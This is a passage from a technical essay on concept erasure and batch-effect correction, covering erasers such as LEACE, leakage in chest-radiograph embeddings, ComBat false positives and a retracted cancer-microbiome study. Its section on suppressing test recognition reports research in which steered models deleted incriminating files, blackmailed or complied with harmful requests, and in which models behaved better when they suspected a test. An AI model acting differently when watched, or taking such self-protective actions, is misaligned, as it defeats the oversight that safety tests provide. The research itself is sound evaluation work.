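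LEACE may overstate it too. In three of the seven models, the loss after LEACE was higher than the loss from word frequency alone. A model that had lost only grammatical information could in principle still use word frequencies, so some of the loss must have another cause. One likely cause is that the edited embeddings differ from anything the later layers received in training. This could also explain the gap between LEACE and SAL. At any one layer, both discard the same directions, as LEACE and mean projection do in the two-number example, but LEACE leaves the remaining information closer to its original position.

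### What a drop in performance shows

A drop in performance after erasure shows that the model relied on something the eraser removed, which may be a correlate of the concept. In the two-number example, suppose a network predicts Y = 1 whenever x2 is above 0.5 and ignores x1. If the noise is normally distributed, the network is right 69% of the time before LEACE erases Z and 62% of the time after, although it never used Z.

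The standard controls would not reveal the mistake. One control deletes a random direction instead. In an embedding with hundreds of other dimensions, this would barely change x2, so the targeted deletion would look much more harmful than the random one. The other control gives the concept's true labels, Z, to a new classifier. Z alone matches Y 80% of the time, so this classifier could be right at least that often, and the network would appear to have recovered more than it lost.

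Dobrzeniecka and colleagues observed such a recovery when they returned the grammatical labels. Accuracy rose to about 97% for all three properties after mean projection or LEACE, compared with 87%, 92% and 97% after INLP. This is good evidence that the newer erasers do less unrelated damage. But 97% is higher than the unedited model's 94.1%, so the labels (or the changes to the network that this test required) supplied more than the erasure had removed.

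Part of speech is correlated with the identity of common words. A determiner is usually "the", "a" or one of a few others, so knowing that a word is a determiner greatly narrows down which word it is. Mean projection and LEACE each lowered accuracy on determiners by 68 points and left accuracy on verbs unchanged. This could mean that the model uses grammar to predict determiners, but it could also mean that erasure removed the identity of those few words.

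In the numerical example, fitting the eraser to balanced data would separate the two explanations. The eraser would leave x2 unchanged, and accuracy would stay at 69%. Balancing the data is harder for parts of speech, since no text can contain "the" equally often as a determiner and as a verb.

### Suppressing a model's recognition of tests

AI developers face the same ambiguity when they edit a model during safety tests. A language model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. To check for this, researchers weaken the model's internal representation of being tested, usually by steering, which adds a fixed vector to the embeddings or subtracts one:

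x′ = x − a × v

Here a is the strength of the edit, and v is the difference between the model's embeddings of two contrasting prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing an ordinary conversation. Steering shifts every input by the same amount and does not delete a dimension. But if v contains part of a correlated signal, steering also shifts that signal.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes such an experiment on a 2025 model. The researchers used 100 scenarios in which the model had an opportunity to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. The unedited model never misbehaved, and in more than 80% of the scenarios it said that it might be in a test. The researchers then suppressed vectors related to testing. Some came from paired prompts, and others from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks embeddings into many learned features. Suppressing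 any of these vectors made the model mention testing less often, and suppressing some of them also led it to misbehave, in up to 8–9% of scenarios. Suppressing ten randomly chosen features of the same strength reduced mentions of testing by less and caused no misbehaviour.

This control makes it unlikely that just any edit of that strength would cause misbehaviour, but it doesn't show that the vectors represented only testing. Anthropic acknowledges that they might combine awareness of a test with ethical behaviour, but considers this less likely because the prompts did not mention good or bad conduct and the features did not appear to encode ethics. In one case the edited model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic suggests that the edit may have made the model take whatever actions were available, or may have impaired its reasoning. The effect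 also varied between tests, with misbehaviour rising to a few percent in a research-sabotage test and staying at zero in one about financial crimes.

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic used a stricter control: vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Only one of the four testing vectors clearly increased misbehaviour. The increase was moderate and consisted mostly of going along with harmful requests and harmful system prompts. The other three vectors and the controls had much smaller effects. Suppression was also incomplete. A second model, trained to describe embeddings in words, still often found signs that Opus 4.6 recognised the test, even when its output no longer mentioned it. An edit can therefore leave much of its target in place while disturbing something else, which corresponds to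 undercorrection and overcorrection in the same data set.

A control vector made from unrelated sentences can itself change a model's behaviour. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* describes how a team at the UK's AI Security Institute replicated Anthropic's experiments on a model with public weights. In a scenario where the model could blackmail someone, a vector made from two sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector designed to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. Steering towards "bottom shelf" usually led to blackmail, while steering towards "top shelf" led the model to say that it was being tested and to refrain. The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably detect a real effect, but wants more evidence.

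The shelf result shows why the type of control matters. Vectors from real sentences are more demanding controls than random subspaces because they provide a comparison with other meaningful changes, rather than with an arbitrary deletion. Many such vectors are needed, since a testing vector with no special effect would still beat ten similar controls by luck one time in eleven.

### Signals that may accompany test recognition

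Suspicion of the user is the most plausible correlate of recognising a test. A prompt that looks like a safety test often also looks like an attempt at misuse, and both may call for caution. Anthropic says that Opus 4.6 may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test. If so, suppressing the vector would remove a safeguard that also works in ordinary use, and the edited model would behave worse than the deployed one.

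The type of misbehaviour gives some support to this reading. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of tests on the later Claude Mythos Preview, reports that suppression again increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. This pattern would be expected if the edit weakened the model's detection of bad requests, but also if the model had no hidden tendency to deceive and only its caution about misuse depended on recognising a test.

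Other experiments have found several signals where a single testing vector assumes one:

- *The purpose of the test.* *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates cases in which the model Qwen3-32B described a request as a test of its abilities from those in which it described a test of its limits. Compliance was 24 to 46 percentage points higher in the first group. A vector that averages the two would mix signals with very different relations to behaviour.
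- *Recognition and response.* *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* splits the testing direction into one part for recognising the situation and another for choosing how to act. Suppressing the second part could change behaviour even if recognition stayed the same.
- *The evaluator.* *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* contrasts human and automated graders. In two of three scenarios, steering towards the automated grader made the model behave worse, and steering towards the human made it behave better. In a comment on the post, one reader suggests that the model associates the word "human" with honest and ethical conduct, so the vector may carry that association too.

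Paired prompts remove some of these correlations by keeping the rest of the text constant, but they don't remove associations that the model learned in training. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the effects also vary between models, so a vector without side effects in one model may have them in another. *SteeringControl*, a benchmark by Siu, Crispino and colleagues, tests for such side effects more generally by measuring whether steering against bias, harmful output or false statements also changes behaviours such as flattery and moral judgement.

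The clearest evidence for steering comes from a model whose behaviour outside tests is known. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add type hints (optional notes about data types in Python code) more often in tests than in ordinary use. Steering made it write code in tests as it did in ordinary use. The steering vector came from the model before this training, so it could not have encoded the new habit directly. But type hints have no natural connection to ethics or caution, so the experiment could not show whether signals related to ethics or caution would survive the same edit.

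*Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage*, an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, uses a balanced design to remove one correlate. It crosses prompt format with framing, as a test or as ordinary use, so that the estimated direction cannot simply reflect format. The direction ranked a random test prompt above a random ordinary one about 81% of the time, but it did not detect when the model was deliberately underperforming. Researchers could cross test framing with harmfulness in the same way, using harmful and harmless requests in both settings. A direction fitted to those four groups would pick up less of the harmfulness signal, and running a probe for harmful requests before and after steering would show how much of that signal the edit had removed.

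## Removing an association overall or only within groups

An eraser fitted to balanced data keeps the wanted signal, which may still be a clue to the concept. Whether that is a failure depends on the aim of the correction:

- *Overall removal.* The corrected data contain no information about Z.
- *Within-group removal.* Among samples with the same Y, the corrected data contain no information about Z. The data may still reveal Y, and Y may still be a clue to Z.

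A correction can achieve both aims if Y and Z are independent, but if they are correlated, it must destroy information about Y to do so.

### Imputation and conditional leakage

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of inferring Z from shared embeddings. *Imputation* is inferring Z from Y alone. In the earlier collection of biographies, 80% of the nurses are women, so anyone who guesses that a nurse is a woman will be right 80% of the time without seeing the embedding. *Conditional leakage* is the information about Z that the embedding adds once Y is known. It exists if, for example, the embeddings distinguish female from male nurses.

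The distinction draws on *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022). The paper found that earlier attacks on trained models revealed no more about people in the training data than an attacker could infer from the same background statistics without the model.

He and colleagues measure inference by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). For two-valued Y and Z, the best AUROC that imputation can reach is:

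imputation ceiling = 0.5 + |a| / 2

a = P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) − P(Y = 1 | Z = 0)

In the example where Y and Z agree in 80% of samples, a is 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.8. An attacker who sees only the embeddings and beats the ceiling must be exploiting conditional leakage. But conditional leakage can still be present when the attacker fails to beat it. For example, suppose Y and Z are independent fair coin flips, and X is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. X alone doesn't help the attacker guess Z, but X and Y together determine it.

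Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) relied on a similar comparison in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*. They built a within-group eraser, with a separate LEACE projection for each task label, into a network that compresses images for transmission. On photographs of faces, an attacker guessed a person's sex with 54.8% accuracy, compared with 58.0% using only the task label (smiling or not). They concluded that the embeddings revealed no more about sex than the task prediction did. He and colleagues' argument implies that this does not follow, because the attacker might have done better among people with the same label.

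### Splitting the covariance

The covariance of X and Z has a part within each group and a part carried by Y. If q is the share of samples with Y = 1, then:

Cov(X, Z) = (1 − q) × Cov(X, Z | Y = 0) + q × Cov(X, Z | Y = 1) + q(1 − q) × D × R

D is the difference between the two groups' means of X, and R is the difference between their shares of samples from batch 1 (Z = 1). In the 80% example, X = Y + 2Z + noise. Within each group, Z has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the batch shift of 2 gives X and Z a covariance of 2 × 0.16 = 0.32. D is 2.2 and R is 0.6, so the part of the covariance carried by Y is 0.25 × 2.2 × 0.6 = 0.33.

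| Correction | Part within groups | Part carried by Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Centring | −0.096 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Two-way model | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Centring makes the total zero, as overall removal requires. But the groups still differ by 0.64 after centring, so the part carried by Y is still positive, and the part within groups must be negative to cancel it. The negative part reflects the reversed gap noted earlier. Within each group, batch 1 is now 0.6 lower than batch 0 instead of 2 higher.

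The same thing happens to a gene that the batch never affected. Suppose its reading is Y + noise, so healthy samples average 0 and diseased samples average 1 in both batches. The batch means are still 0.2 and 0.8, so centring gives the gene a batch effect: healthy samples now average −0.2 in batch 0 and −0.8 in batch 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, this gene predicts the batch of a patient with a known diagnosis with an AUROC of only 0.66, but the sum of 25 such genes with independent noise would reach 0.98.

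LEACE has the same effect in the two-number example. It keeps x2 − 0.3 × x1. Because x1 averages 2 units higher when Z = 1, the remaining quantity averages 0.6 lower within each group when Z = 1.

### Why the two aims conflict

He and colleagues proved that, when Y and Z are associated, no representation that keeps a linear task signal can achieve both aims, even if each aim requires only equal means. The proof takes any score that a linear classifier might compute from the embeddings:

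1. If within-group removal succeeds, the score's mean depends only on Y. Call it g0 for Y = 0 and g1 for Y = 1.
2. Among samples with Z = z, the mean is therefore g0 + P(Y = 1 | Z = z) × (g1 − g0).
3. The means for Z = 1 and Z = 0 then differ by a × (g1 − g0).
4. Overall removal requires this difference to be zero. Since a is not zero, g1 must equal g0, so the score doesn't separate the task groups on average.

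The conflict is between the aims themselves, so no linear eraser can avoid it, not even SPLINCE, which uses the task label to preserve the task's covariance. Nonlinear erasers face a corresponding conflict if they make the embeddings fully independent of Z.

The theorem also shows which comparisons become less accurate after overall removal. In the 80% example with normal noise of standard deviation 1, a diseased sample has a higher reading than a healthy one from the same batch 76% of the time. After centring, a diseased sample from batch 1 averages only 0.4 higher than a healthy one from batch 0 and has the higher reading 61% of the time. These pairs make up 64% of all diseased–healthy pairs. A diseased sample from batch 0 averages 1.6 higher than a healthy one from batch 1 and has the higher reading 87% of the time, but these pairs make up only 4% of the total. The overall AUROC is therefore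 0.67, compared with 0.76 if the analyst had subtracted exactly 2 from batch 1.

### Task-conditional LEACE and the two-way model

He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which uses the LEACE formula with different directions. It computes the covariance of the embedding with Z separately in each task group and deletes both resulting directions from the whitened data. Fitting it requires labels for Y and Z, but the fitted eraser applies the same formula to every new embedding without labels. In the two-number example, both directions lie along x1, so TC-LEACE leaves x2 intact. If the directions differ between groups, LEACE cannot remove both, even when Y and Z are uncorrelated, because it deletes only one direction for a two-valued concept.

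The two-way model in genomics serves the same purpose, since it estimates the batch effect by comparing samples within the same group. In an unbalanced design, it therefore leaves a linear trace of the batch. This trace, the 0.15 in the table, comes entirely from the disease difference.

Unlike TC-LEACE, the two-way model subtracts the same batch shift from every group. In the 80% example, if batch 1 raised healthy samples by 3 and diseased samples by 1, the model would subtract 2 from both, leaving healthy samples 1 unit too high and diseased samples 1 too low. TC-LEACE would remove both differences, but it would also delete everything else along those directions, including real differences between patients.

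Both methods depend on samples in which Y and Z differ. As Nygaard and colleagues point out, an error in the estimated batch effect acts as a new batch effect. If Y and Z are completely confounded, each group contains only one value of Z, so the covariance within groups is zero. TC-LEACE would then meet its guarantee without changing the data, and the whole batch effect would remain and look like an effect of disease.

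### Chest tubes and pneumothorax

He and colleagues tested both aims on a realistic case in which a hospital wants to share embeddings of chest radiographs so that others can train models to detect pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). Doctors may treat pneumothorax by inserting a chest tube, which is visible in the image, so the embedding may reveal a patient's treatment history as well as the diagnosis. Here Y is pneumothorax and Z is the chest tube.

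The data were 19,237 images from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. Of these, 3,196 showed a pneumothorax, 1,423 showed a tube and 1,253 showed both. A pneumothorax appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without one, which gives an imputation ceiling of 0.886.

The main experiment used embeddings from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest radiographs. The team fitted the erasers on one set of patients, trained the attackers on a second, and tested on a third. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network as attackers and used whichever did better on validation data. To measure conditional leakage, they also gave the attacker the diagnosis and compared only images with the same diagnosis.

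| AUROC | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Detecting a tube, diagnosis unknown | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Detecting a tube among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear attacker only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

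LEACE passed two common privacy checks. A linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, but LEACE guarantees this for any data. The attacker without the diagnosis scored 0.804, below the imputation ceiling. Yet among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.771. An audit that ignored the diagnosis would also have ranked TC-LEACE as the leakier method, although the two leaked almost equally among patients with the same diagnosis.

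LEACE reversed the gap in the linear classifier's pneumothorax scores. Before erasure, the classifier distinguished pneumothorax with a tube from images showing neither with an AUROC of about 0.95, compared with 0.89 for pneumothorax without a tube. After LEACE, these figures were 0.61 and 0.81, so cases with a tube were now much harder to detect than cases without one. After TC-LEACE, the figures were 0.89 and 0.85. Part of TC-LEACE's advantage may come from letting the classifier keep using the tube as a shortcut, but TC-LEACE also did better than LEACE on pneumothorax without a tube.

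TC-LEACE lowered the linear classifier's accuracy only about a quarter as much as LEACE did, but it did not protect new patients better. Neither method guards against nonlinear attackers, and the linear guarantee holds only on the data used for fitting. TC-LEACE had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from only about 100 images with a tube but no pneumothorax. When the team fitted the erasers to the embeddings they would release, a linear attacker scored 0.502 and 0.483 in the two diagnosis groups after TC-LEACE, compared with 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE.

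Two other networks, DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP, gave similar results. TC-LEACE again avoided about three quarters of the linear loss, but its conditional AUROC was higher than LEACE's, by 0.025 for DINOv2 and 0.023 for BiomedCLIP.

### Residualising the embeddings

Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023) proposed another correction for chest radiographs in *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*. They regress the embeddings on age, sex and race, and keep the residuals. For a single binary label, this amounts to subtracting each class's mean from its embeddings. In one set of embeddings, it reduced the AUROC of a linear classifier for sex from 0.979 to 0.507.

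That test measures only overall linear removal. He and colleagues used the method to hide chest tubes in embeddings, then gave the diagnosis to a neural-network attacker trying to detect the tubes. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the tubes were easier to detect after the edit than before. The attacker's conditional AUROC rose by between 0.066 and 0.142 in the three networks, and in BiomedCLIP it went from 0.803 to 0.946.

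He and colleagues point out that residualising also subtracts the part of the covariance due to the diagnosis, which creates a reversed gap. The edit may also have written the tube label into the embeddings, as EleutherAI found with oracle LEACE. The experiment did not separate these two causes.

### Results on faces, birds and biographies

The chest-tube study covers one strongly associated pair of variables. To test other pairs, He and colleagues used CelebA, which contains 202,599 photographs of faces labelled with attributes such as "smiling" and "wearing earrings". They tested four networks on each of 85 pairs of attributes, treating one attribute as the task and the other as the concept. The values of |a| ranged from 0 to 0.684.

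Conditional leakage remained high in every network after LEACE, with an average conditional AUROC between 0.860 and 0.900 and at least 91.5% of the original conditional leakage still present. The benefit of TC-LEACE depended on how strongly the attributes were associated. He and colleagues measured how much of a linear classifier's AUROC loss came from pairs of images that differed in the concept. In the most strongly associated third of attribute pairs, this loss was 0.031 to 0.039 with LEACE, and TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of it. In the middle third, TC-LEACE made almost no difference. In the weakest third, it was slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it can delete two directions instead of one.

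Before the experiment, the team planned to test for a benefit across all 85 pairs, but the result was not significant after correction for multiple tests, which raised the p-values from between 0.014 and 0.039 to between 0.056 and 0.109. The evidence supports TC-LEACE only where the association is strong. A data owner can check this before editing the embeddings, because a formula based on the theorem, applied to the unedited embeddings, predicted the loss caused by LEACE with an average error of about 0.003.

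Pont and Garth found conditional leakage in other data by training a separate linear probe for the concept within each task class. They scored the probes on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). LEACE lowered the score from 98.6 to 95.1 for gender in biographies of nurses and surgeons, and from 85.7 to 72.4 for the background in photographs of land birds and waterbirds. After LEACE, a linear probe trained on all the biographies together could not detect gender, but probes trained within a single profession could still identify it almost perfectly.

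### Choosing between the two aims

Within-group removal suits privacy when people have agreed to share data for a particular task. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *fundamental leakage* for what the task label reveals about other attributes. Someone who shares the label cannot hide what others can infer from it. The paper also proves that, when the input does not fully determine the label, no useful representation can limit the leakage of every other attribute to this level. Users of an eraser can therefore aim to protect only the attributes they name.

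Fundamental leakage can also be harmful. Jayaraman and Evans note that imputation adds risk unless the attacker already knows the relevant statistics. In one test on Texas hospital records, they checked the 100 patients an attacker ranked as most likely to be Hispanic. Using imputation, an attacker with 5,000 other records was correct for 62% of these patients, while one with only 50 records was correct for 24%. Access to the internals of a model trained on the hospital data raised the accuracy of the attacker with 50 records to 50%. An attacker could similarly learn a correlation from shared embeddings that preserve it.

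In research on algorithmic fairness, overall removal corresponds to *demographic parity*, in which a classifier's predictions have the same distribution for every value of Z. Within-group removal corresponds to *equalised odds*, in which the predictions have the same distribution for every value of Z among people with the same true label. If a disease is more common in one sex, overall removal suppresses a real difference that a diagnostic model may need. But if the labels themselves reflect discrimination, as past hiring decisions might, within-group removal preserves that discrimination because it conditions on the labels.

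*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) argues that the choice depends on how the data arose. The goal is predictions that would stay the same if only Z changed. If Y causes the text (for example, a reviewer's rating shapes the review), such predictions must be independent of Z within each value of Y. If the text causes Y (for example, readers vote on whether a review is helpful) and an outside factor affects both Y and Z, the predictions must be independent of Z overall.

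To test this, they trained BERT on product reviews with a penalty for either overall dependence or dependence within groups, then swapped positive and negative adjectives in the text. The penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to the swaps. When Y was the product category and shaped the text, the penalty for overall dependence made predictions more sensitive than training without a penalty. Independence is only a partial test, because *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) shows that satisfying it does not indicate how close a predictor is to the ideal.

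Within-group removal is usually better for testing whether a network uses a concept because it preserves more task information, as fitting the eraser to balanced data does. But it cannot test a concept that never varies within groups, such as the part of speech of "the".

Genomic studies that compare known groups also need within-group removal, because overall removal shrinks the difference they measure. Within-group removal requires Y, which is unavailable to an analyst searching for unknown disease subtypes or a company releasing embeddings for tasks its users will choose later. Overall removal requires only labels for Z, and it is the better choice when the goal is to hide the association between Y and Z. It can also give more protection against attackers who do not know Y. In the chest-radiograph study, such an attacker detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.804 after LEACE and 0.857 after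 TC-LEACE.

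## Protecting the wanted signal by using its label

If a correction removes wanted signal because batch and group are correlated, one remedy is to give the method the group labels. ComBat and limma's removeBatchEffect both accept them. Like the two-way model, they then estimate batch effects by comparing samples within the same group, so the group difference is preserved on average. But in an unbalanced design, a standard test on the corrected data can find group differences that do not exist. SPLINCE offers a comparable option for concept erasure.

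### How errors in the batch estimate become group differences

Nygaard and colleagues trace the problem to the error in the estimated batch effect. Take 12 samples from groups A and B, in two batches:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Batch 2 | 5 | 1 |

Suppose a gene doesn't differ between the groups or the batches, but random noise leads the model to estimate that its values are 0.6 units higher in batch 2. The correction then subtracts 0.6 from every sample in batch 2. That batch contains five of the six A samples but only one of the six B samples, so the average for A falls by 0.5 and the average for B falls by 0.1. This shifts the groups by 0.4 units relative to each other. In a balanced design, both averages would fall by 0.3, and the difference between the groups would not change.

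A later test compares the group difference with the scatter of samples within each group. It treats the samples as independent, although the error shifted all the samples in a batch together, so it underestimates the uncertainty. Under the earlier formula, each batch contributes an effective sample size of 1 × 5 / 6, or 0.83, for a total of 1.67. A test that ignores the batches compares two groups of six, which gives an effective sample size of 6 × 6 / 12, or 3. It therefore overstates the effective sample size by a factor of 1.8, which equals 1 / (1 − ρ²) for a correlation ρ of 0.67 between batch and group.

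More samples do not help. They make the estimated batch effect more accurate, but they also shrink the test's estimate of uncertainty, so the ratio stays at 1.8. In a large study with this design, a test meant to flag 5% of unaffected genes would flag about 14%. The problem is worse at strict thresholds, which genomic studies depend on because they test so many genes. At p < 0.001, about 280 of 20,000 unaffected genes would pass instead of 20.

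### The random-number check and two reanalyses

Nygaard and colleagues demonstrated the problem using a worked example from the manual for sva, the software package that includes ComBat. In the example, the user runs ComBat with group labels and then tests every gene for group differences. They kept the example's batches and groups but replaced the readings with random numbers. Random numbers contain no real group differences, so the p-values should have been spread evenly between 0 and 1, but too many of them were small.

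They then ran the check on the 1:5 and 5:1 design with 12, 120 and 1,200 samples. They added random batch effects to 10% of the 20,000 genes, because ComBat's shrinkage reduces the problem in large samples that have no batch effects. The excess of small p-values persisted as the sample grew. An analyst can run this check on any study before looking at the results, because it needs only the batch and group labels.

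Nygaard and colleagues also reanalysed two published data sets. The first compared cells treated with Copaxone, a drug for multiple sclerosis (34 samples), with cells treated with a generic version (11 samples). The laboratory had used 17 chips, and several held samples from only one treatment. After ComBat correction with the treatments protected, 2,011 genes differed significantly at a false discovery rate (the expected share of false positives among the genes reported) of 5%. When they left the data uncorrected and included the chip in the statistical model, only 11 genes met that threshold.

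The count of 2,011 genes does not come from the original study, whose team prepared the data differently and counted two technical replicates of each sample as separate observations. The two drugs may still act differently despite the figure of 11, because a design this unbalanced has little power to detect real differences.

The second data set came from the original ComBat paper and compared control cells with cells whose TAL1 gene had been inhibited. Running ComBat and then testing gave 1,003 significant probes (the spots on a microarray that measure genes), while including the batch in the model gave 377. This design was much closer to balanced, with 6 treated and 2 control samples in one batch, 3 and 4 in the second, and 9 and 6 in the third. By the formula, ignoring the batches overstates the effective sample size by only 6%. Nygaard and colleagues found that the distributions of p-values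 did not differ greatly between the two analyses. The number of significant probes can change a lot when many lie near the threshold, so the drop from 1,003 to 377 makes the exaggeration look worse than it was.

Their main advice is to balance the design or, failing that, to include the batch in the final statistical model. If neither is possible, an analyst can calculate how far the design overstates the sample size, or repeat the analysis on a random subset as large as the effective sample size. A more cautious option is to treat the results as a ranked list of candidates for further study and disregard the p-values.

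### Modelling the correlation between corrected samples

Li, Zhang and colleagues, including ComBat co-developer Evan Johnson, accept this diagnosis and propose a repair. They describe the problem as a correlation between corrected samples. Every sample in a batch contributes to the batch's estimated mean, so subtracting that mean makes the corrected samples correlated. In a batch of two, for example, readings of 3 and 5 become −1 and 1. The two corrected values are always negatives of each other, so together they hold only one independent piece of information. The correlation is weaker in larger batches. In an unbalanced design with protected groups, it also extends across batches and depends on the samples' groups.

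Their method, ComBat+Cor, has three steps:

1. Correct the data with ComBat.
2. Calculate the correlations between corrected samples from the batch and group labels.
3. Test the genes with generalised least squares, a form of least squares that allows for correlated samples.

The third step requires inverting the correlation matrix, which is impossible after correction because some of the corrected values are determined by the others. The analyst therefore adds a small amount of artificial noise to the matrix.

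Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data that copied the design of a real bladder cancer study, with 57 samples in five batches. Three of the batches each contained only cancer samples or only controls. Of the 20,000 simulated genes, 2,000 differed between the groups. According to the earlier formula, this design causes the sample size to be overstated by a factor of 1.9, which alone would raise a 5% false-positive rate to about 16%. ComBat's false-positive rate in the simulation was 14.6% to 15.5% when batches differed only in their averages.

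The next table shows results for small differences between batch averages. Each cell gives the false-positive rate, which should be 5%, followed in brackets by the share of true differences detected.

| Analysis | Unbalanced, small differences in spread | Unbalanced, large differences in spread | Balanced, small differences in spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 33.3% (97.3%) | 22.6% (93.1%) | 0.9% (99.9%) |
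| Batch in the model (one-step) | 5.1% (98.5%) | 8.1% (90.0%) | 4.8% (99.9%) |
| ComBat | 18.3% (99.6%) | 3.4% (98.2%) | 6.8% (99.9%) |
| ComBat+Cor | 4.8% (98.6%) | 0.6% (94.0%) | 4.0% (99.9%) |

In the first column, ComBat reported 3,264 genes at a nominal false discovery rate of 5%, but 39.4% of them were false positives. ComBat+Cor reported 2,001 genes, of which 3.7% were false positives, and missed only 52 more true differences than ComBat.

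The second column shows that two-step correction can also understate significance. When batches differ strongly in spread, ComBat may overestimate a gene's noise, which makes the later test too conservative. ComBat+Cor makes it more conservative still, so Li, Zhang and colleagues recommend ordinary ComBat for such data. For ComBat+Cor, they recommend an artificial noise share between 0.1/n and 1/n for n samples. With far less noise, ComBat+Cor detected only 18% of the true differences in one setting.

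On the two real data sets, ComBat+Cor reduced the number of significant genes from 1,928 to 0 for the Copaxone comparison and from 730 to 269 for TAL1. Li, Zhang and colleagues note that other statistical models have found differences between Copaxone and the generic.

When batches differed little in spread, including the batch in the model worked as well as ComBat+Cor and needed no noise setting. ComBat+Cor is therefore most useful when a later analysis can't include a batch variable but can allow for correlated samples. Li, Zhang and colleagues leave its effect on classification and clustering to future research.

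### The cancer microbiome dispute

A dispute over microbes in tumours shows how a classifier can exploit patterns that normalisation introduces. *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (Poore, Kopylova and colleagues, 2020) reported distinct microbial signatures for most of 33 cancer types. The team had searched 18,116 samples in The Cancer Genome Atlas, an archive of tumour sequences, for genetic material from microbes. Several centres had sequenced the samples, so the team normalised the data with Voom-SNM, a procedure that removes the effects of specified technical variables while protecting those of a specified biological one.

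Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, identified two errors. The first was that the original analysis misclassified millions of human sequences as bacterial. In bladder cancer samples, for example, the average *Streptococcus* count fell from 560,000 to 36 when they repeated the analysis with a cleaner database.

The second error was in the normalisation. The most important feature for recognising adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, was a virus that infects shrimp. In the raw data, this virus had a count of zero in every sample but one, which had a count of two and was not from this cancer. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 adrenocortical samples had the same value, and only 77 other samples had a value that low. A classifier could therefore use this value to recognise the cancer, even though the virus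 was not detected in any adrenocortical sample.

To measure the extent of the problem, Gihawi and colleagues selected samples and microbes for which every raw count was zero. They replaced each zero with its normalised value and trained classifiers for 32 cancer types on these values. The median sensitivity was 0.94 and the median specificity 0.90. For 14 cancer types, the classifiers were at least as accurate as the original ones. As in the random-number check, the raw data contained no signal. They concluded that the near-perfect association between microbes and cancer types was "simply put, a fiction".

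*Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024), a reply from the original team, points out that the normalisation never received the cancer type. *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses* (Tonkin-Hill, 2023) acknowledges in a correction that the protected variable was the sample type, such as tumour, normal tissue or blood. Protection could therefore have exaggerated differences between tumour and normal tissue, but not directly those between cancers.

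Another possible explanation is that the sequencing centres handled different mixes of cancers. *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure* (Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer, 2023) notes that Voom turned zeros into other numbers and that the adjustment for technical variables then added false variation. If the adjustment subtracted a different amount at each centre, identical counts would end up with different values that reveal the centre, much as oracle LEACE can write a label into embeddings. If one centre also handled most samples of a particular cancer, those values would carry some information about the cancer type. This is a conjecture, since Gihawi and colleagues say they do not know exactly where the normalisation went wrong.

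Sepich-Poore and colleagues defended the normalisation by training classifiers separately within each of seven sequencing centres. Classifiers trained on raw and normalised data were equally accurate and relied on similar microbes. This supports the team's claim that the raw counts differ between cancers, but it doesn't show that the normalisation was harmless in the pooled data used for the published classifiers. Subtracting a centre's estimated effect shifts all its samples equally, so tests within one centre can't detect any false signal that the subtraction creates between centres.

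*Nature* retracted the original paper in June 2024, with all the authors agreeing. According to the notice, reproduced in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024), expert review had confirmed that some findings were affected and that the corresponding conclusions were no longer supported. Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* reports that Rob Knight, who led the study, called the retraction warranted but maintained that the main conclusions are true.

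Later evidence has favoured the critics. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* (2024) recounted the microbes in 5,734 samples and found that many earlier counts were more than 1,000 times too high. Steven Salzberg, a member of Gihawi's team who also worked on the later journal version, says in ecancer's *In extensive sequencing study scientists find few links between cancer and microbiome* that the researchers found no association between microbes and many types of cancer. The error also affected other research. In *Retraction Note*, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin (2025) withdrew a study that had used the same data to predict patients' survival, because they could not reproduce its results with an updated method.

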